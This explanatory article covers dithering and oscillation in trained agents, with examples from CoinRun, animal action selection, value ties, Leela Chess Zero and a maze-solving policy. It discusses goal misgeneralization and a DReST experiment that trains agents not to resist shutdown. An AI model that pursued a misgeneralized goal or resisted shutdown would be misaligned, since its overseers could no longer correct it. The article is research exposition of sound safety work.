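# Indecision, dithering and oscillation between competing targets in trained agents

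## What dithering is, and three explanations of it

Dithering is repeated switching between two or more available targets or actions, so that an agent reaches none of them or reaches all of them late. Researchers who study animal behavior have used the word for decades. It also applies to software agents, which here are programs that have learned from experience how to act step by step in a game, a maze or a computer system. Some of these agents dither in situations unlike the ones they trained on.

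Dithering differs from a better-known failure, in which an agent moves competently to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places instead, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

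A dithering agent in the same level would head toward the coin, turn toward the far end, turn back, and perhaps run out of time between the two.

### Policies, values and two ways to fail

Reinforcement learning trains an agent using numerical rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the current screen of a game, and takes an action, which sometimes earns a reward. In CoinRun, the coin gives 10 and everything else gives 0. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which is a prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation, or from a particular action in that situation. Distant reward normally counts for less than near reward, so being five steps from a coin has a higher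 value than being ten steps from it.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork, and its policy gives the left path a probability of 0.51 and the right path 0.49. Under greedy choice, the agent takes the most probable action, so it always goes left. Under sampling, it draws an action at random according to the probabilities, so it goes right nearly half the time. This difference hardly matters if the agent passes the fork only once, but it matters a good deal if the agent can turn around at the next step and face much the same choice again.

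Greedy choice can also trap an agent in a loop, a sequence of states or steps that it repeats without making progress. The CoinRun agents were feedforward networks, which carry nothing over from one screen to the next. If such an agent chooses greedily and returns to an earlier screen, it takes the same action as before, and in a game where nothing else moves it will repeat the same cycle forever. Sampling eventually breaks the loop, but it also causes some random turns in places where the agent would otherwise have gone straight.

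Moving the coin is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now faces. Langosco and colleagues divide the resulting failures into two kinds. In the first, the agent loses its capability and no longer does anything sensible. Their talk slides illustrate this with a CoinRun screen whose altered contrast corrupts the agent's input. In the second, goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. Goal misgeneralization is also fairly easy to reduce in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin.

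Dithering doesn't fit cleanly into either kind. Between turns, the agent may walk well, avoid every hazard and take the shortest route to its current target, so it has hardly lost its capability. But it doesn't competently pursue a single wrong goal either. Sorting runs by outcome would misclassify it. Langosco and colleagues counted a CoinRun run as a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, so an agent that used up its time turning back and forth would presumably be counted with agents that cannot jump. The formal version of their distinction compares how well a goal-directed policy and an undirected one each account for the agent's path. They call this division somewhat restrictive and note that systems made of several agents do not fit it naturally. A single agent with two learned tendencies that pull in different directions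 may have the same problem.

### The hungry and thirsty animal

Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, placed midway between food and drink, would stay stuck there. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the puzzle became known as Buridan's ass. The donkey is deadlocked and never sets out, whereas a dithering animal sets out but keeps changing its mind.

In the second half of the twentieth century, biologists and robot builders studied this as action selection, which means choosing the most appropriate action from a repertoire at each moment. In one simple theory, an animal has a separate "drive" for each need, and the strongest drive takes control. In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) described how this goes wrong. An animal slightly hungrier than it is thirsty travels to a northern plain for food, takes one bite, and is now thirstier than it is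 hungry. It then makes the long journey to a southern lake, takes one sip, and heads north again.

An animal that always attends to its larger need can spend most of its time walking. Suppose food and water are ten steps apart, and each step or mouthful takes one unit of time. The animal starts at the food with a hunger of 20 mouthfuls and a thirst of 19.5. One mouthful of food reduces its hunger to 19, so thirst becomes the larger need and the animal walks to the water. One mouthful of water reduces its thirst to 18.5, so hunger becomes the larger need and it walks back. This switch happens after every mouthful. To satisfy both needs, the animal takes 40 mouthfuls and makes 39 crossings, which takes 430 units of time, including 390 spent walking. If it had finished eating before going to drink, it would have needed 50.

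That assumes the needs don't grow in the meantime. If both grow, the dithering animal gets one mouthful every 11 units of time, alternating between food and water. It can't keep up once each need grows by more than one mouthful every 22 units, and it can then die even though it eats or drinks at every visit.

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, tested several theories of action selection on a simulated animal that had to feed, drink, mate, keep clean and escape predators. When its drives depended only on internal deficits, the animal dithered somewhat, and it would walk over good food because another need was stronger at the time. A version of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's model did worse. In that model, each need fills a reservoir, and the relevant act empties it. In Tyrrell's first implementation, a single mouthful emptied the food reservoir completely,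 so the animal immediately turned to something else.

### Persistence and its price

The standard remedy is persistence, which means the agent switches activities only when the other need exceeds the current one by some margin. Tyrrell justifies this on the grounds that an animal that switches must spend time before it can do anything useful about the other need.

If the animal in the example has a margin of five mouthfuls, it eats 6 mouthfuls before thirst leads by enough, crosses, drinks 11, crosses back, eats 11, crosses, drinks the last 9, and returns for the last 3 of food. It makes four crossings instead of 39 and takes 80 units of time instead of 430. The typical stay is about twice the margin, because the need the animal is satisfying starts out ahead by about the margin, and the animal stays until the other need is ahead by the same amount.

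A larger margin would save still more walking, but one reason not to finish one need first is that something may interrupt the animal. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, score a simulated animal at the moment of interruption by adding the squares of its two remaining deficits, which penalizes one large deficit more than two moderate ones. By that score, after 25 units of time, the dithering animal in the example has a penalty of 666, the animal that eats its fill first has 380, and the one with the margin of five has 306. By time 50, the animal that eats its fill first has met both needs and has a lower penalty than the one with the margin of five. The best margin therefore depends on how far apart the targets are and how soon an interruption is likely. Tyrrell lists persistence as a requirement,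 along with the ability to break off feeding when a predator appears.

A fixed margin is one way to build in persistence. Tyrrell used another in his drive model, letting the sight or memory of a target add to the drive, and the dithering stopped. The drive to drink became proportional to the water deficit plus the deficit times the strength of the water stimulus. When the animal is at water, the stimulus is near its maximum of one, which roughly doubles the drive. If food is then out of sight and forgotten, the animal keeps drinking until its water deficit is about half its food deficit. The form of the rule matters because a plain sum of deficit and stimulus would send a sated animal to drink whenever it saw water, while a plain product would leave an animal dying of thirst with no drive to drink if no water was in view.

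Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida proposed a different device in 1985, positive feedback, which Marshall and colleagues restate in modern form. The tendency *v* toward an activity is the deficit *x* plus a feedback term *f*, and the feedback changes at the rate

*df/dt* = −*β* · *dx/dt* − *α* · *f*.

While the animal eats, its food deficit falls, so *dx/dt* is negative and the first term increases the feedback, which strengthens the tendency to eat. The second term makes the feedback fade. The parameter *β* sets the strength of the feedback, and *α* sets how fast it settles.

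Marshall and colleagues added cross-inhibition to this, so that each tendency also suppresses the other in proportion to its own strength. Minsky had recommended the same arrangement, which he called cross-exclusion, because it makes a small initial lead grow until one competitor locks out the rest. Marshall and colleagues tested it by simulation, varying the travel time and the rate of interruption, and in every combination the best settings they found included cross-inhibition. The gain was modest. Settings with strong cross-inhibition came within 3% of the best penalty they found, and on average just over 12% separated the best settings from the worst. They also had to start the two deficits slightly apart, at 10 and 10.1 in the runs they illustrate, because their model contains no randomness and, like the donkey, can't choose when the deficits are exactly equal.

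All of these devices need some trace of what the animal is doing now. Halfway between food and water, with the same hunger and thirst, an animal with a switching margin should sometimes continue to the food and sometimes to the water, depending on which it set out for. A policy that depends only on the present observation cannot tell these cases apart unless the observation happens to show which target the animal was heading for. Animals may keep this trace in slow-changing chemistry. Bryson (2008) argues in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* that hormonal control survives in higher animals because the chemical states behind drives and emotions outlast the brain's electrical signals, and so help reduce dithering between high-level goals.

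Real mice persist even when switching takes almost no effort. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) held hungry and thirsty mice in front of two equally easy-to-lick spouts, one with liquid food and one with water. The mice took one reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched, rather than alternating to keep the two needs level. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the size of the needs did. About a fifth of the recorded neurons carried information about the coming choice before the odor that announced a trial. This persistence looks like commitment, which means continuing toward a chosen target until the agent reaches it or new information gives a reason to change, although the mice seem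 to switch partly by chance.

### Three explanations, and a fourth possibility

A trained agent that wavers may do so for the animal's reason or for some other. There are three main candidates.

Competing influences are separately learned tendencies inside one agent that favor different targets, with strengths that depend on the situation. Shard theory, an account of how trained agents come to have values, calls them shards. One would expect them to show up under distribution shift. If the coin always lies at the right-hand end during training, a tendency to approach coins and a tendency to run right lead to the same actions, so training doesn't settle which should win when they conflict. Once the coin is moved, whichever tendency is stronger at the moment determines what the agent does, and its strength may change with every step. If this explanation is right, the agent should go straight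 to one target when an experimenter removes the other or weakens the tendency that favors it.

An agent can have two learned targets without dithering. The CoinRun agent had two learned parts, an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates values and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, while the actor had learned to move right. When they made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent never wavered because only the actor chose its actions. Shared control can also work well. The best performer in Tyrrell's simulation was a mechanism, extended from one by the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton, in which every need influenced the decision up to the final choice of action. It averaged a fitness score of 8.31, against 6.23 for the drive model, partly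 because it could pick a compromise such as a step that led toward food and away from a hazard. Shared control causes trouble when the targets allow no compromise and each influence favors a first step that is useful only if the agent also takes the later steps toward the same target.

A value tie, which is a simpler explanation, occurs when two or more actions have estimated values that are equal or differ by less than the errors in the estimates. An agent that stands five steps from each of two equal rewards, and moves left or right with equal probability at every step, will need 25 steps on average to reach either. An agent that chooses greedily with accurate values escapes the tie at once, since a single step in either direction makes the reward on that side nearer and therefore better. With inaccurate values, a greedy agent can shuttle between two adjacent squares indefinitely if the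 estimates favor moving right on the left square and left on the right square. This too should get worse after a distribution shift, because the estimates were not trained on the new situations. The explanation predicts wavering wherever the action gap, the difference between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, is small. Moving one reward close enough that the gap exceeds the errors should end the wavering.

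The hungry animal's needs are nearly equal, but its actions differ in value, so a value tie does not explain its behavior. After the first mouthful, finishing the food and then going to drink would satisfy both needs in 49 units of time, while crossing now, drinking its fill and coming back would take 59. An agent that rated its actions by their long-run results would clearly favor staying. The animal leaves anyway because its rule compares only its needs, not the time spent walking. An agent's value estimates can therefore help distinguish the two explanations. If it keeps turning back when those estimates plainly favor going on, a tie cannot be the cause.

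Control failure is wavering caused by missing memory, misread observations or compounding errors, and it does not require a rival target. An agent might forget which corridors it has tried, mistake one junction for another, or drift slightly off course and overcorrect. This can look exactly like a struggle between two goals, especially to an observer who expects one. If control failure is the cause, the wavering should continue when only one target is left, and a clearer view or a working memory should reduce it. The explanations can also combine. For example, a small lapse of memory may cause wavering only when the agent stands between two nearly equal options.

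Wavering may not be a fault. Minsky remarks that his animal's habit would cause no trouble at a dinner table, with food and drink both in reach. Marshall and colleagues show that when switching carries no penalty, rapid alternation that keeps the two deficits equal is provably the best strategy for their animal. An agent may also turn back because it has noticed a danger or needs another look at something before it decides. Counting turns alone cannot show whether they are useful, but one test is to force the agent to go straight. It should do worse if the turns were useful and better if it was dithering.

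### Wavering within one attempt and choosing differently across attempts

Dithering happens within a single attempt. It is easy to confuse with picking different targets in different attempts.

Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, so that it had to follow either the shape or the color. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, leaving aside those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The 89% shows how the choices divide over different mazes. It doesn't show whether the agent went directly to what it chose, and neither would a figure of 50%. They also mention that the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, which sounds more like a control failure than a divided preference.

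Dithering within an attempt and variation between attempts can each occur without the other. One agent might go straight to the left-hand target in half of its attempts and straight to the right-hand one in the other half. Another might turn back six times in every attempt but always finish on the left. A tally of final destinations would make the second agent look perfectly consistent. Detecting dithering requires data on the path, such as how often the agent reversed, where it did so, and how much longer it took than the direct route would have.

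## Ties between values: a corridor with two rewards and a chess engine that is already winning

A tie between values is the simplest explanation of dithering, and an imaginary corridor shows how much a tie can explain. The corridor is eleven squares long, with a reward of 1 on each end square. The agent starts in the middle, five steps from either reward, and its run ends when it reaches one of them.

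### One step breaks an exact tie

A reward's value shrinks with distance because designers multiply it by a discount, a number slightly below 1, once for every step to the reward. With a discount of 0.9, the reward at each end is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.590, from the middle square, so going left and going right are exactly tied. The program still has to output an action, and a trivial detail decides which one, such as which action comes first in its list.

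If the agent takes a step left, the left end is four steps away and worth 0.656, while the right end is six steps away and worth 0.531. The agent had no reason to choose left at first, but now it has a reason to continue, which gets stronger with every step. So if the values are discounted and consistent (each square's value is the discount times the value of its best neighbor), an exact tie leads to an arbitrary choice but not to dithering.

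The trouble starts when the values are estimates. How much error the agent can tolerate depends heavily on the discount, as these values for an agent one step left of the middle show:

| Discount | Value of left end | Value of right end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6561 | 0.5314 | 0.1247 |
| 0.99 | 0.9606 | 0.9415 | 0.0191 |
| 0.999 | 0.9960 | 0.9940 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a discount of 0.99, the agent turns back if it underestimates the value of going left by 0.01 and overestimates the value of going right by 0.01. At 0.9, errors of that size don't make it turn back. A designer can't simply choose 0.9, though, because a reward 100 steps away would then be worth less than 0.00003, leaving the agent almost nothing to learn from.

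The difference in value between a right step and a wrong one stays small even when the agent is farther from the middle. Two steps to the left, at a discount of 0.99, the values of heading straight for each end differ by 0.038, twice as much as one step from the middle. But the agent is choosing only its next step, and after a step to the right the left end would still be nearer. If the agent then turned back, the mistake would have added only two steps, one out and one back. The wrong step is therefore worth 0.99⁵ and the right one 0.99³, a difference of 0.019 again. In general, if the nearer end is *n* steps away and the discount is *γ*, the difference is *γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*²). At a discount of 0.99, that is about 2% of the value on every square except the middle one.

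### Why the loop never ends

If a greedy agent's value estimates favor going left from the middle square and right from the square to its left, the agent moves back and forth between the two. If the corridor is deterministic and the agent can see exactly where it is but has no memory, it can't escape, because whenever it returns to a square it repeats the moves that brought it back there. The corridor has nine squares between its two ends, so after nine moves the agent has either reached an end or been on some square twice. If it has been on a square twice, it will never reach an end.

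Trained agents can fall into loops like this in unfamiliar levels, where their estimates are likely to be worse. The proof depends on all of its conditions, since a moving opponent, a random event or a step counter in the observation can each break the cycle.

Sampling actions also breaks the loop. If the agent moves from each of the two squares to the other with probability 0.9, it has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the pair at every step and leaves after ten steps on average. It has a 12% chance of still being there after twenty. With a probability of 0.99, the average rises to 100 steps. After leaving, the agent samples again on the next square, so it may come straight back instead of reaching a reward.

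### Widening the action gap

The corridor's 0.019 is an action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, trace small gaps to how standard methods value a mistake. These methods calculate its value as if the agent will make it once and then act perfectly, as in the corridor. But an agent that makes a mistake because its estimates are wrong will probably make it again in the same situation.

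In their example, an agent can eat cake for a reward of 1 or abstain for nothing. Each time it eats, it has a 50% chance of moving permanently to a bad state. The penalty there makes eating once and then always abstaining worse than never eating by only a tiny amount, *ε*. An error of that size is enough to make the agent eat, and it then eats every time until it reaches the bad state. Compared with always abstaining, this loses the agent *ε*/(1 − *γ*/2), or nearly 2*ε* when the discount *γ* is close to 1.

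The standard update rule, the Bellman operator, sets an action's value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues changed it so that, when an action leaves the agent in the same state, the rule calculates that action's value as if the agent will repeat it. They prove that the best action stays best and that the gap between it and the others grows. They also analyzed a related rule, advantage learning, which Leemon Baird introduced in the 1990s. At each update, their version subtracts from an action's value a fraction *α* of the amount by which it falls short of the best one. Repeated updates eventually multiply the gap by 1/(1 − *α*). With *α* at 0.9, the corridor's gap of 0.019 would become 0.19, and an error of 0.01 would no longer turn the agent around. Where two actions are exactly tied, the gap would stay at zero,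 which is harmless in the middle of a discounted corridor.

They tried the first method on a simulated bicycle that an agent had to balance and ride to a goal one kilometer away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so a successful ride took at least 50,000 steps and no single action mattered much. The grid used to estimate values had cells that each covered 36 degrees of direction, but one step typically turned the bicycle less than a fifth of a degree. In early rounds of training, the standard rule produced riders that stayed upright but circled the goal forever, while the modified rule soon produced riders that reached it.

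On 60 Atari video games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN, a standard value-learning agent, on 37 games and lower on one. A version that also favors repeating the previous action did better than DQN on 35 and worse on one. Small gaps therefore probably lower agents' scores, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from less dithering. Bellemare and colleagues didn't count reversals, and they suspect that wider gaps also reduce a known tendency of such agents to overestimate values. Later papers, including *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) and *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), have kept their two requirements, that a best action stays best and that gaps grow.

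### Lamport's argument about bounded time

The corridor agent breaks its tie instantly because a program can compare two stored numbers in a fixed time. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that physical things can't always decide within a fixed time. His example is a donkey on a line between two bales of hay, at positions 0 and 1. If the donkey starts at either bale, it stays there. The argument assumes that the donkey's position at any given time limit depends continuously on where it started, so a small enough change in the start makes only a small change in the result. As the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the final position must then pass through every value in between. Therefore, however the donkey chooses, some starting points leave it between the bales when time runs out. A longer limit may shrink this range of starting points but never eliminates it.

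Lamport applies this to a driver who has to decide whether to cross a railway line ahead of a train. For some arrival times the driver starts across, hesitates, and perhaps switches between brake and accelerator several times, which is dithering in the full sense. A rule such as "stop if you can't decide" doesn't help, because the driver must then decide whether the rule applies. Random noise doesn't help either, because it is as likely to push one driver into indecision as to push another out of it.

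In practice the chance of failure can be extremely small. The same problem occurs in computers when an outside device sends a signal at an arbitrary moment and a circuit has to determine whether the signal arrived before or after the current instruction. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that it still has not settled falls exponentially with time, so engineers allow it a little longer. A trained agent's choice between two stored numbers is easier still, because the numbers are already discrete.

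A moving agent, however, decides again at every step, and its path depends on all those decisions. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and must steer left or right around an obstacle. The task closely resembles another of Lamport's examples, a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road. The trained agent steered toward whichever side of the center line it was already on. The researchers then added a small error to its position readings. The vehicle still cleared the obstacle when it started to one side. When it started on the center line, it kept misreading which side it was on, so each small turn canceled the last and it drove into the obstacle. In a second task, an agent had to move a point around a circle to a target. When the point started directly opposite the target, it was still near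 its starting position after four seconds.

Both cases combine a value tie with a control failure. The noise was small enough that it caused failure only where the two directions were almost equally good.

De Priester and colleagues used the same kind of persistence that stops a hungry and thirsty animal from walking back and forth. They trained one policy for going left and another for going right, let the regions in which each applies overlap, and had the vehicle keep its current policy until it left that policy's region. Noise smaller than the overlap could then no longer make the vehicle switch back. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) also uses persistence, on a real robot that picks the highest-rated action from a learned table. Removing the persistence rule made the robot reverse its heading more often, although its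 basic ability to reach the goal came from the table.

### A chess engine that is already winning

In the last row of the corridor table, the discount is exactly 1, so both ends are worth 1 from every square, and so is every step in either direction. The values are accurate, but there is no gap between the actions. An agent that follows these values can pace back and forth forever while always choosing an action with the highest value. Advantage learning can't help, because it multiplies the gaps by ten and they are all zero.

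Chess is close to this case, because a win counts as one point whether it takes 30 moves or 130. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to predict the winning percentage that the chess engine Stockfish assigns to each possible move. The network plays the highest-rated move without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded 100%, however many moves away it was. A checkmate in two and a checkmate in ten therefore have the same value in the training data, and any difference the network predicts between them is error. As a result, the network can switch from one winning plan to another and even let the game end in a draw.

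That network also receives the current position with almost no record of earlier ones, so it is nearly the memoryless greedy agent of the corridor. It can't tell when a position has already occurred twice and a third occurrence would make the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues get around the indecision by having Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

The best-known case is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, its network takes in the current position and up to seven earlier ones, and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. In April 2020, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the TCEC, a leading computer chess championship, with 17 wins, 12 losses and 71 draws. *Tracing the Thought of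 a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, one of Leela's newer networks, plays at grandmaster level without any search.

In the month of that victory, users on Leela's forum discussed how badly it seemed to play endgames. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), the developer Dietrich Kappe replied that its results were quite good and the games were just ugly. Another user explained that Leela gives pieces away when doing so doesn't change its predicted result. Chess players call its aimless moves in won positions "shuffling".

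Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted an example from the following month in the TalkChess forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). Leela was playing Stockfish and, in Brausch's view, had been winning since move 40. By move 128 Stockfish had only its king left, and Leela had a king, a knight and a pawn one step from promotion. Leela took seven more moves to promote the pawn, and made it a rook where almost any player would choose a queen. On move 143 it left the knight where Stockfish's king could capture it.

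That left a king and rook against a king, an ending in which best play always forces checkmate within 16 moves. Leela's king moved to the far side of the board, back toward the middle, and out to the edge again. Leela began closing in at about move 176 and gave checkmate on move 192. The checkmate came on the 49th move after the capture, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

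The timing suggests a value tie rather than a lack of skill. While plenty of moves remained, almost any move preserved the win, so their winning probabilities were nearly equal. As the limit approached, a wasted move began to reduce the chance of winning. Leela's score, displayed in units of a pawn, fell from about 70 just after the loss of the knight to about 7 on move 183. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) gives a formula for converting scores to expected results, though for a slightly later version than the one Brausch used. By that formula, a score of 70 corresponds to about 99.8% of the point, a score of 20 to 98.8%, and a score of 7 to 96%. The large differences between scores in the earlier part of the ending were therefore differences of about one percentage point in the expected result.

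Some users suspected that Leela was short of thinking time late in the game. This game is evidence against that, though it is only one game on one person's computer. Leela spent eight to eleven seconds on each of the five moves, 161 to 165, that took its king away from its opponent, and often less than four seconds on the moves that forced checkmate.

### Accurate and aimless at the same time

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured how well Leela plays endings with three or four pieces, including the kings. Databases hold the perfect solution to every such position, so the researchers could check each of Leela's choices. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

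With a strong network and no search, Leela made no mistakes in the 24,692 positions tested with a king and rook against a king. Across about 20.6 million four-piece positions, it made a mistake in about one in 430. Searching with 400 simulations per move reduced this to about one in 29,000 and left no mistakes in the three-piece endings.

These figures are compatible with Brausch's game. Walking the king to the far side of the board is not a mistake by this definition, because the position stays won, and neither is giving away a knight that Leela doesn't need. An engine could score 100% without ever delivering checkmate. Haque and colleagues leave to future work how often Leela would run into the fifty-move limit.

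Their examples also include more dangerous near-ties, where the estimates are close but the true results differ. In one position, one king move wins and another only draws. The network rated the drawing move slightly higher, at 0.283 against 0.271, and a small search chose it. A longer search corrected the error by examining the positions that follow.

### The moves-left output

In the TalkChess thread *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, one contributor argued that there was nothing to fix. If speed mattered, the contributor wrote, chess would award 1 point for winning in 100 moves, 1.1 for winning in 90 and 1.2 for winning in 80, and Leela would learn to finish sooner. Like a discount, this scoring would make faster wins worth more. It would also change the game, since an engine might risk a certain win for a quicker one.

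The version of the engine that the developers announced in May 2020 supports networks with an extra output, the "moves left head", which predicts how much longer the game will last. The estimate of the result is unchanged. In a winning position, the search gives a bonus to moves that lead to a shorter game, and in a losing position it favors moves that lead to a longer one. This breaks ties between winning moves, as distance does in the discounted corridor.

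The developers kept the bonus small. Leela Chess Zero's settings for a later TCEC final cap it at 0.1, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.30 raised the default threshold for applying the bonus from 0 to 0.8, so it now matters only when one side is far ahead. In an even position, a preference for short games would only distort the choice of move.

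Pfannschmidt, in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, told users that with suitable settings they would "most likely see much less shuffling in won positions". Players' reports broadly agree that the output reduces shuffling considerably but doesn't eliminate it. This evidence is anecdotal, but the remedy also helps test the explanation, because a small preference for shorter games would do little if Leela shuffled because it couldn't find a way to win.

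The network's record of earlier positions could in principle also help. A contributor to *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* imagines an agent between two levers, much like the agent in the corridor. If left was the correct first step, it is also the correct second step. Only the two straight walks are worth considering, and an agent that can see its last move can ignore every other sequence of steps. Leela had such a record and still shuffled. The record makes commitment possible, but training must also reward it, and in a won ending Leela scored the same whether it committed or shuffled.

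### Is jittering harmless?

Many game-playing agents jitter, alternating rapidly between actions that seem to cancel out. An early DQN agent playing Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, twitched the paddle back and forth while the ball was far away. Observers often take this as a sign that an agent is stupid.

It's fair to reply that twitching doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Animals avoid useless movement because it uses energy and risks injury, but most game agents face no penalty for moving. If the paddle's position doesn't matter for the next second, all actions, including "do nothing", tie for best. If this explanation is right, the jitter should fade when the choice matters or when movement is penalized. Informal observation supports this. The Breakout paddle seems to move more smoothly as the ball approaches, and robot designers routinely get smoother behavior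 by adding a small penalty for movement.

Jitter may still be a symptom of unstable value estimates. If an agent rates left above right, then right above left, then left again while the screen barely changes, its estimates are fluctuating more than the situation is. This does no harm when the actions are equally good, but the same fluctuation can reverse a choice that matters. The bicycle that circled its goal had this problem because the differences in value between its actions were tiny but real. Jitter can also make learning harder, since an agent that takes many pointless actions has more trouble working out which one earned the reward.

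Shuffling in chess shows that even true indifference can do harm if it goes on long enough. Suppose an engine has a one-in-430 chance of throwing away the win on each move, which is Leela's average rate without search in four-piece endings. Forty needless moves would then throw away about 9% of its wins. At Leela's rate with search, one in 29,000, they would throw away about 0.14%. These are rough estimates, because positions in real endings don't come up at random, but they suggest why a habit that would harm a weaker engine does little harm to a strong one. Indifference can also do harm without changing the theoretical result. As one user pointed out on Leela's forum, an engine that gives up its queen in a drawn position keeps the draw but loses any chance that a fallible opponent will make a losing mistake.

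It matters whether the agent's actions are equally good or the agent only estimates that they are. Forcing the agent to keep going, the same test that distinguishes useful turns from dithering, can settle this too, because the results should not change if the jitter is harmless.

### Choosing at random and then sticking to the choice

An agent can be indifferent between two options without dithering between them. One group of researchers trained agents to behave this way, as a step toward AI systems that would not resist being shut down. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In one grid, a run lasted four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one.

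Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. The researchers trained others with a reward function called DReST ("Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories"). It divides the value of the coins collected by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so that a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out with the same reward. It then reduces the reward each time the agent repeats a length within a series of runs. At the setting the researchers used, an agent that has already made seven long runs and three short ones gets only about two-thirds as much reward for another long run as for a short one. The agent can't observe what it did in earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to press the button with a probability of one half and then collect as much as possible in either case.

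The trained agents pressed the button about half the time. They went on to the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and to the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. Their choices looked indecisive over many runs, but they didn't waver within a run.

The researchers gave each agent two scores, one for how evenly it divides its runs between short and long, and one for what share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose. An agent that dithered in front of the button might do well on the first score but would do badly on the second, because four moves leave no time to turn back.

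These agents have no memory, so something outside them has to preserve the choice. In the grid, the button disappears when the agent presses it, and the agent's observation includes whether the button is still there. After the press, the agent has a different best action and no reason to choose again. In the corridor at a discount of 0.9, the first step preserves the choice by making one end clearly better. In a won chess ending, moving the king one square changes almost nothing, so Leela faced much the same choice on the next move.

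## The maze agent that goes to the cheese or to the corner

Leela had one goal and too many equally good ways to reach it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that seems to have two goals, and several researchers have since studied its internals to find out how it chooses between them.

The agent appears on screen as a mouse in a maze. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right, and the agent learned to reach it nearly every time. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

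The agent is a neural network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so information spreads only a short distance per layer. The network takes in the whole maze at once but has no memory. Only the mouse moves, so in a given maze the action probabilities depend only on which square the mouse is on. The mazes are up to 25 squares wide and contain no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares.

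### Predicting which way it goes

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the agent chooses between the cheese and the corner at random or according to the layout of the maze. In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. They therefore used mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate.

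The researchers recorded the agent's runs in 10,000 mazes. It reached the cheese in 69.1% of them, so always predicting the cheese would be right that often. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns measurements into a probability, to 8,000 of the runs to predict from four distances whether the agent would reach the cheese. The regression was right in 83.3% of the 2,000 mazes held back for testing.

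Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), largely the same team, repeated the analysis more carefully in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They started with 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the top-right block. Always predicting that the agent would get the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. In the table, a negative coefficient means that a greater distance makes the agent less likely to get the cheese.

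| Distance | Coefficient, first study | Coefficient, second study | Accuracy without it, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 | 81.7% |
| Decision square to top-right block, straight line | +1.326 | not used | – |

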